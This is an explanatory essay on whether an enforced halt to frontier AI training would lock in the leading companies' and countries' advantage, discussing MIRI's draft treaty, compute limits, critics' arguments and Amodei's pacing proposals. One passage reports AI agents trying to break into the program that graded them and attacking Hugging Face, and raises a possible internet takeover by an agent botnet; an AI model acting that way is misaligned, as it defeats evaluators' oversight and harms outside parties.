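# Would a halt to frontier AI development lock in the current leaders' advantage?

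## What a halt would stop and what it would leave in place

A frontier halt is an agreed and enforced stop to training or researching artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable than today's, with existing models still in use. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude. People who favour a halt fear that these companies will create something beyond human control before anyone has learned how to make it safe. A separate objection to a halt is that it would also stop the competition, with the present leaders still in front. This is usually called lock-in, meaning a ranking that lasts because the halt removes the ways followers could change it.

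Suppose developer B needs six more months of work to produce a model as good as developer A's best when a halt takes effect and both stop training. Before the halt, both were still improving their models. Afterwards, B's lag becomes a fixed difference in quality between two finished models, and whether B may close it depends on the rules of the halt. If the rules let B train up to the level A has already reached, B catches up. If they forbid any training run as large as A's last one, A can go on selling the better model for as long as the halt lasts.

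Six months is a realistic figure for the American lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers trail American ones by about six to seven months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and the gap between the leading American companies is rarely more than a few months (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

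### How developers make, run and copy models

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer first runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model (pre-training), then adapts it to particular tasks (post-training). Running the model, called inference, applies the weights to a user's request without changing them.

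Both activities need compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years at full speed, or a thousand of them about twelve days.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can run or alter these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. When a developer keeps its weights secret, rivals can still learn from the model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term "drafting", which also covers the use of published methods, cheaper data and stolen secrets. It estimates that without drafting, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months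 behind, about twice the present gap. Developers can also reach the same ability with less compute as training methods improve, which is called algorithmic progress.

### A halt, pacing and delayed release

People use words like "halt" and "freeze" loosely. StanislavKrym's title is one example, since Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and kept smaller research projects going in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) uses "freeze" where the critics in the story were talking about a slowdown among the largest companies.

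Anthropic deliberately ran frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it, an approach called pacing. A government could impose pacing by limiting the compute that companies use, or their use of AI to automate AI research. Amodei has written two essays in favour of pacing, but he rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes this line and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

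Delayed release is milder still. A developer holds a finished model back from the public, usually to test it, while its own researchers keep working. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. ChinaTalk does not count delayed release as pacing because it does not slow the growth of capabilities.

The three policies affect B differently. If A slows its own development and B does not, B can catch up and overtake A. If A delays its releases, B has fewer new models to learn from, and A's real lead may even grow without outsiders seeing it. In a halt, B has nothing newer to learn from and cannot lawfully overtake A, but A has also stopped advancing. An argument about who gains from a slowdown therefore needs further work before it applies to a halt, and much of the public debate over "freezing" AI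 skips that work.

### A worked design

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025, four of its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Signatories would agree not to develop superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how near that point is, the draft's working provisions cover the steps towards it: large training runs, certain kinds of research, and chips.

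The limits on training, which a technical body could later move, are these:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from special exemptions |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Ban |

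Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, and training operations can at least be counted. They also set the ban's compute threshold low to leave a margin for error. It is below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 exceed 10²⁵.

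This case is unfavourable for B. If A's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP, B may lawfully use only a tenth of that on a new one, and would have to stop a half-finished run of 10²⁵ FLOP. B would still have some options. It can use any training method on the approved list, and Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at the limit will be better, perhaps much better, than models of that size were in 2025. It can also run open-weight models. It could presumably distil A's model too, within the limits and with the inspectors' consent, because the draft counts any process that adjusts a model's weights as a training run and does not single out distillation.

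The commentary cites a precedent for limits below the existing maximum, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. The draft differs in a way that matters for A and B, because it lets the owners of models above the line keep and run them, whereas the naval powers gave up ships they already had. Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for exempting what already exists, which is known as grandfathering. They want to preserve the benefits of present-day AI, and nobody can recall published weights.

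Limits on compute would not hold for long if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has historically cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate B could make up a tenfold shortage of compute in a little over two years, and so could everyone else, until dangerous models fitted on ordinary computers. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and faster chips and better ways of making them. Where the technical body prohibits such research outright, signatories may not fund, teach or publish it either. This would keep a follower short of chips from using better methods to reach the frontier, and it would also stop the leaders' researchers from doing the work they excel at.

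Chips would stay in use under supervision. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. The threshold is 16 because that many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Companies would keep ownership, and large data centres would stay where they are. Factories could keep making chips if inspectors could track each one, but the governing council could cap yearly output.

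Most of today's uses of AI would continue. Companies could keep running existing versions of ChatGPT and similar services. Developers of narrow systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars could continue their work, in some cases with permission for training runs that the ban would otherwise prohibit. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting (instructing a finished model), so firms could still improve products built around a fixed model. However, the commentary would also restrict advances in inference algorithms that raise a model's abilities.

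The permission to run old models rests on a judgement that is now dated. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, and that if models could, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. Mynavi News reports that by November 2026 Amodei was asking legislators to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. A halt agreed now might have to forbid some uses of the best existing models, which would affect their owners most.

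Other designs would leave the leaders with different assets. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group propose a "hardwired pause", which would end the production of chips suitable for training and replace them with chips that can only run approved models. Some of the new chips would have one model's weights built into the circuit. Old training chips would gradually go out of service, and the group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Chips made for one developer's model would be of no use to another developer, so much would depend on whose models were approved.

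### Why both the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with the two leading states, which together have enough influence to bring in or restrain others, and gives them the only initial seats on its governing council.

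Control of hardware supports the same conclusion. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. China is trying to reproduce each step. In a later post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI argues that a coalition that included China, the United States and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Only members would get access to supervised chips.

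No such halt is in force. The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 does not restrict development and has no means of verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. President Trump has since said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also reports a Democratic congresswoman's call for an urgent pause. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt is missing. Their draft is still the fullest account of what a halt would involve, and Lifland, who wants a pause followed by an international deal, links to it as a deal worth negotiating.

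### Stocks, flows and two kinds of lead

A halt would stop the flow of better models but leave the leaders with what they already hold on the day it begins: trained models (some perhaps unreleased), chips and data centres, customers, the data those customers generate, skilled staff, and influence over the rules.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would not confiscate any of the leaders' assets, but it would affect some more than others. Companies could keep running their models with little further training, and keep using their chips under inspection. They would also keep their customers and data. Researchers would keep their knowledge, but much of their work would be prohibited. According to the commentary, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Influence would shift to governments, because the American and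 Chinese governments would sit on the council and companies would not.

A halt would leave the leaders' existing assets in place, but those assets can still shrink. Chips wear out, employees leave, rivals copy or steal technology, and customers find that a cheaper model is good enough. Whether the ranking lasts depends on how quickly the leaders' assets lose value and how quickly followers can build up their own. A halt would also stop the frontier development that leaders were using to stay ahead and that followers hoped to use to overtake them.

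The answer can also differ between companies and states. If A and B are both in California, the halt affects a ranking of companies, and B can rent chips from the same cloud providers as A or hire people away from it. If B is in Hangzhou, the gap between states also matters, as do export controls, the location of chip factories and seats on a council. A halt could preserve the American lead over China but not the order of the American companies, or the reverse.

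A halt can affect the leader's absolute advantage, meaning how much its model can do, differently from its relative advantage, meaning how far it is ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's model can do 80 of 100 useful tasks and B's can do 70, and that two more years of open competition would have taken them to 95 and 90. A halt that keeps B from catching up leaves A at 80, which is 15 tasks fewer than it would have reached, but ten ahead of B instead of five. If the rules let B catch up, A loses its lead as well. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their own plan, while critics of a halt expect the leaders to keep their lead. In this example, the rule on how far B may train is enough to determine which of them is right.

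## The case that a halt would fix today's ranking

Most people who publicly argue that a halt would lock in the current ranking are behind the leaders or speak for someone who is. They made this argument often in September 2026, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing and two rivals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk, backed him. Most were criticizing a slowdown that a few American companies would arrange among themselves. Their reasoning applies better to an enforced halt, which would also bind the companies that are behind.

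### Smaller companies

David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, told Allyn, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He thinks his institute's own model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates, so Bellamy has a competitor's interest and is linked to a Gulf state that wants to move up the ranking.

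A halt would turn those six months into a difference in quality that buyers would still notice years later. OpenAI and Anthropic also both hope to sell shares to the public, and Bellamy thinks a follower that cannot close the gap would find it hard to compete with them when they do, presumably because investors would see no way for it to catch up.

His prediction about market share goes further than this mechanism supports, because buyers also look at price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, many users have moved from expensive models such as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Followers could keep a good part of the market even if a gap in quality lasted for years, particularly for work that does not need the strongest model.

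Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Toronto company Cohere, which competes with the leading labs, was more worried about what those labs have besides their models. He told Allyn that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution (the means of reaching customers). Frosst was objecting to a private arrangement, and he didn't address a halt that governments agreed and enforced. But his point about those assets also applies to a halt, since the MIRI draft would let companies keep them.

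Alvaro Bedoya served under President Biden on the Federal Trade Commission, an American agency that enforces competition law, and Allyn reports no commercial stake of his. Bedoya said that when powerful incumbents lock up a market, their rivals can no longer compete on product, quality or service, and have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close. If he is right, the gap would widen during a halt, because the leaders could pick up the staff, customers and perhaps chips of each follower that failed. But his remarks do not account for the money followers would save. A halt would spare them the cost of frontier training runs, which may be their largest expense, so some might survive longer than they would in a race.

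Perplexity, which sells an AI search service that competes with the leaders' chatbots, told Allyn that scepticism is warranted whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. This suspicion is common among critics, but it does little to support the lock-in argument, because a halt could fix the ranking even if everyone who proposed it were sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but still concludes that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already carries out, so the companies that had to adjust would be its competitors.

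Karpf objects to the industry supervising itself, not to slowing down as such, and he counts coordination with China among Amodei's potentially good ideas. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the subscribers who brought an antitrust suit against the four companies that September also accept slowing for safety but reject a private agreement to do it.

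Mistral and other European companies have accused their American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance, according to Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, sells models that compete with those of the current leaders. It made the accusation while rejecting Anthropic's call for pacing, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has since said that Mistral will not slow down, according to Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*.

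Mensch's most useful support for the lock-in argument comes from a newspaper column about European investment rather than a halt, summarised in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. He disagrees with Europeans who think Europe can leave the expensive models to others and prosper by building applications, as companies did on the internet. Unlike the internet's protocols, he argues, a closed AI model has an owner, and the model determines what an application built on it can do. The owner can raise the price, retire a version or cut off access, as Anthropic did for a time with two of its models in June 2026. Mensch expects that a Europe without its own models would get only "second tier export versions". If he is right, a company barred by a halt from training a better model could not make up for it by building a better product on someone else's. Open-weight models would partly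 solve this, but Mensch thinks it is a mistake to rely on those that others create.

### China

A leading country can also restrict what its rivals buy. In his essay, Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development and for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that the United States would keep its lead. Chinese commentators have treated the two proposals as one plan.

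Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes two commentators on why Americans would want a slowdown. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that anyone who is ahead and finds it harder to stay there will want everyone else to slow down, and that American companies had become nervous as they watched Chinese models improve fast. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, said that American companies have invested huge sums without gaining an overwhelming edge, and that the risk of runaway AI gives them a face-saving excuse. Li thinks that American executives and politicians agree, despite their differences, that competition in AI will decide whether their country remains dominant.

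Neither of them explained how a halt would hold China back, and Ma does not expect one. He thinks no company will slow down, and that each wants the others to stop while it continues. That gives China good reason to distrust a promise to slow down, but it is a weaker objection to a treaty whose inspectors could check that training had stopped on both sides.

In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said that the front-runners want to turn short-term technical leads into "lasting institutional barriers". A technical lead shrinks as others learn how the leader did it, while a rule stays in force until someone with the power to change it does so. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than later entrants can. Both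 were discussing rules that American companies had proposed, but a treaty is also an institutional barrier, and is usually harder to change than a company's policy.

An editorial in China Daily, another state-owned newspaper, objected to China's exclusion. It compared the coordination among Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and supported talks between the two governments on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The MIRI draft would largely meet the objection about exclusion, because China would help to run the agreement from the start.

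These newspapers speak for a state that is behind in AI. China Daily thinks American chip curbs failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, and analysts in the Global Times think no barrier can stop China's open-source development. If American barriers do not work, they do not lock in the leaders' advantage. A halt that Beijing had signed would be different, because the Chinese government would itself have to stop DeepSeek and Moonshot from training better models. Chinese developers have found ways around American export controls, but they would find it much harder to evade their own government.

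Chinese developers would also have to stop trying to catch up, which is what they are now working hardest at. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that they are trying to move faster to narrow the gap. Because they have less compute and progress more slowly, they think AI that could improve itself beyond human control is still a long way off. To them, a halt would mean giving up their chance to catch up in exchange for protection against a danger they consider distant.

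Export controls would make a halt a worse deal for China. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute. Under a halt with export controls still in place, China could not catch up by training better models, or buy the chips to run its existing models as widely as American companies run theirs.

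### Countries outside the agreement's centre

An agreement that satisfied Beijing could still fix everyone else's place below the United States and China. MK (2026) makes this point in an Indian newspaper article that supports a pause, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. He wants governments to agree on capability levels that would trigger more testing or a temporary halt, with outside inspectors and a fixed review date. But he warns that American and Chinese companies could use a pause to preserve their lead. Unless it came with wider access to AI, public-interest computing and systems in local languages, he writes, it "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". He treats lock-in as a design fault that negotiators could correct.

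India is trying to build its own models. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that the government has chosen 20 model projects to support and had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time by July. If all those hours were divided equally among the 20 projects, on H100s running at full speed, each would get about 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP. The real shares will be uneven and mostly smaller, because the programme also supports other work. Still, the figure is close to the 10²⁴ ceiling in the MIRI draft. The largest Indian projects might break the ban, and many of the rest would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors.

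Officials in Delhi have said that India has no reason to pause its research, since it is not at the frontier. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian research institute, told CNA in *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that restraint at home would not stop foreign companies from selling AI to Indian customers, and would only keep Indian firms and workers from capturing the gains. He was talking about adoption and about one country acting alone, which would plainly be unfair to that country. But part of his complaint would still apply under a worldwide halt. Foreign developers would keep selling their finished models, and Indian developers could not lawfully build models to match them if the training cap were as low as MIRI's.

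### The argument in premises

Applied to an enforced halt, and without the guesses about motive, the critics' reasoning comes to this:

1. **Followers rise by training better models.** Mensch's doubts about applications support this, and so does the effort that Chinese developers put into training. The premise would fail if followers could copy or distil their way to the level of the models that already exist. It would also fail if followers were not going to rise anyway. Should an open race carry the leaders further ahead, a halt would cost the leaders more than it cost the followers.
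2. **A halt forbids that training.** This depends on the training cap and on who sets it.
3. **The leaders' other assets keep working.** The test is how long installed chips stay valuable, and whether customers, data and skilled staff remain with the companies that have them now. Influence over the rules is an asset too.
4. **So the gap lasts.**

The conclusion follows only if the premises are read strictly. Training has to be the followers' only effective way to move up the ranking, since any other route would stay open during a halt. The leaders' assets also have to hold their value. A data centre that still works but loses half its value in three years does not protect its owner's position for ten years.

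The case for lock-in is stronger between the United States and China than among American companies, provided that the agreement leaves export controls in place. American followers have much easier access to the leaders' suppliers and staff than Chinese followers do, which weakens the claim about other assets for American companies.

Even if every premise holds, the gap lasts only as long as the halt. Whoever holds the most chips when training resumes might pull ahead again at once, or newer chips might have made the old ones nearly worthless. The leaders also would not necessarily profit from owning the better model for ten years. They would earn more only if buyers would pay extra for it and cheaper rivals could not win those buyers away. Showing that a halt would work like a cartel therefore requires evidence about prices as well as rank.

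## The case that a halt would cost the leaders more than anyone

Critics who are behind the frontier fear that a halt would keep the leaders in front. American officials have been saying nearly the opposite, that a halt would put the United States behind China. Some people who want a halt agree that the leaders would lose the most, and think the sacrifice is worth asking for. Both the officials and these supporters usually treat the United States as the leader, though its companies would bear part of the loss.

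### Stopping alone and stopping together

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September 2026 that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. On the same day President Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "who wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

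Johnson and Bessent were describing a country that stops while its rival carries on, and the MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty for a halt agree with them about that case. But Bessent was predicting how Beijing would behave. If Beijing signed an agreement and inspectors could confirm that Chinese training had stopped, his reason would no longer apply, and the remaining worry would be cheating.

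Johnson told CNN that if the companies pushing the frontier wanted to slow down, "that's fine", and two days later he said that they can regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). But China would catch up just as fast if American companies slowed by choice as it would if Congress made them, so he must object partly to Congress making the decision. He also warned against smothering American innovation.

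Trump's remark works better as an objection to an agreed halt. If the first country to reach some level of AI wins a great prize, then a halt takes that prize away from the country most likely to win it, even if every country complies.

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have modelled AI development as a race between two players. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the outcome in their preprint depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth outcome, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it.

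A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows why it matters who stops. Winning the race is worth 100 to either country, and a loss of control by either is worth −300 to each. If both race, the leader wins seven times in ten. A country that races alone wins unless it loses control. If both halt, each gets 0.

| | Leader, 10% risk of losing control | Follower, 10% risk | Leader, 20% risk | Follower, 20% risk |
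|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 33 | −3 | −4 | −36 |
| Only the leader halts | −30 | 60 | −60 | 20 |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leader's 33 in the first row is 0.9 × 0.7 × 100, its chance of a safe win times the prize, minus 0.1 × 300 for the risk. If it halts alone, its payoff falls from 33 to −30, which is the loss Johnson and Bessent have in mind. If both halt, the leader still gives up 33 while the follower does slightly better than in the race, so at this level of risk only the leader loses from an agreed halt.

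At a risk of 20 per cent, both countries do better by halting together than by racing, so the leader gives up nothing on balance. But the follower would still gain 20 by secretly breaking the agreement, so the leader would need inspections. The leader's sacrifice depends on how dangerous the next models are, and some people who build them think the danger is high. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

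It also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is worth 300 instead of 100, both countries prefer to race even at a 20 per cent risk. The New Indian Express makes the same point about the Leuven model. It argues that Trump, who says the winner of AI wins, and Bessent, who says nothing else would matter, both assume the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for an agreement that both sides would rationally keep.

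The table leaves out what the two countries would earn from their existing models during a halt. If the lock-in critics are right, the leader would score more than 0 when both halt, because it would still have the better models. It would then give up less by halting, which might persuade it to sign.

### What the leaders would give up

Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, has proposed that the United States negotiate a freeze with China. Neither country would be stopping alone, but the one in front would still give up the better chance of winning. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty for the same reason. A halt would mean forgoing gains in income, science and military strength, and the leaders' share of the loss is different in each.

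The leading companies' heaviest loss from a halt would be income. Karpf notes that Anthropic, as it prepares to sell shares to the public, has been boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, meaning what every possible customer might spend on products like its own. By then it had made a profit for two quarters in a row. The New Indian Express put the expected value of the listing above $2 trillion. Investors who pay that much are mostly buying profits from models that nobody has trained yet, and a halt would cancel or postpone those profits.

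Trump went further on 14 September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He did not explain how that would happen. A halt could well cut a company's stock market value, but bankruptcy is less likely, because the company would also stop paying for frontier training runs while its existing models went on earning money. The companies most at risk would be those that had borrowed to build data centres for training and could not fill them with other work.

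Followers that sell cheaper models would lose less from a halt. Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks tracked by Larridin, an AI measurement platform, at around a fifth of the cost of American models, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). American frontier models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks, where they can presumably charge the most. A halt would stop the leaders from extending that advantage to harder tasks. Cheap models could still do everything they do now, although Chinese developers would lose their chance to compete for the harder work.

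The loss to science would be spread much more widely. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a halt would hurt patients everywhere, including in countries with no AI developers. The leaders would lose more than others only in patents, prestige and the first use of new discoveries. Some of the benefits would survive, because the MIRI draft allows work on narrow medical systems to continue and existing models would remain available to scientists. Axios reports that OpenAI said in September that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A halt that exempted finished models might let OpenAI keep using that model.

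How much military strength the United States would give up is the most disputed of the three. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. If a lead can give China that power, it can presumably give the United States something similar, and the United States would give up that possibility by halting.

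Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't stop alone but thinks Amodei hasn't shown that better models lead to military domination. A drone needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines as well as software. A country can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another, and an advantage may disappear with the next release. He would count a lead as decisive only if it changed what one side could do to the other, such as by enabling a cyberattack that the victim could neither detect nor recover from. By that standard, the United States might lose little military power from a halt in the near future.

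An overwhelming lead could also be dangerous to the country that has it. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A leader that halted would give up some power but also remove a reason for others to attack it.

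### Amodei's plan for slowing down and staying ahead

Amodei has tried to avoid this sacrifice. He wants to slow frontier development without stopping it, and to keep the United States ahead throughout.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because developers use AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that graded them and launched an attack, unrelated to their task, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

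He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are good subjects for such research, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have, so they can examine its training processes as well as its finished models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try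 to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

The American lead determines how far the second step can go. Kumari reports Amodei's argument that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If American developers drop to half speed, China catches up in 12 months. If export controls also cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of full speed, it takes 24 months. If American developers halted completely, China would catch up in six months without the controls and only eight with them. These speeds are invented, and they leave out Chinese developers' reliance on American models, which ChinaTalk thinks would make them slow down too.

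Amodei therefore wants a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Besides the limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, he asks the United States and its allies to stop smuggling, unauthorised distillation and the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants companies to protect their models' weights from theft. Kumari reports that he thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. His company, Anthropic, made a similar argument in a paper on the rivalry with China, which described the main task for the United States and its allies as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage" in compute.

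Keeping such a lead may be hard. NDTV reports that Trump maintains controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China some strong ones, such as Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies can rent better chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The United States also risks retaliation, because China can restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and American data centres use many Chinese components. If the controls don't keep strong chips out of Chinese companies' reach, American developers will have less room for caution than Amodei hopes.

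He says that any deal with China must either be one both sides can reliably verify or be narrow enough that a breach would not give the cheating side an existential military advantage. The first level of cooperation he describes is a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as making bioweapons with AI. More ambitious agreements would cover tests for acute risks and a global standards body, then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The highest level is a broad limit on the rate of development, up to a full pause, which he thinks is much harder to achieve because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

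Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The column in The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The MIRI draft addresses this by putting inspectors inside the data centres, which governments would find more intrusive than satellites.

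In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they train and use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The fourth principle would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors. Under the fifth, the authorities could block training or deployment when a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

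The fifth principle is the closest Amodei comes to proposing a halt. It could stop a company, but only until its safeguards improved. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, responded to the essay by calling for a ban. Since American law would not bind developers in China, Amodei again relies on the American lead to make the delay possible. According to InfoCom's summary, he reasons that stricter export controls would help the United States stay ahead and so give companies room to develop more carefully.

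Anthropic has adopted some of this without waiting for a law. It plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained advanced model to help with research on later ones, and dozens of its technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 still to follow. Amodei says that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its mission. This argument covers only one company's sacrifices, and so far it rests on his own account of the decisions.

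Amodei still rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, points out that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. The other two reasons would apply to any halt, however many countries joined, and Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain in the essay why he thinks AI can be built safely.

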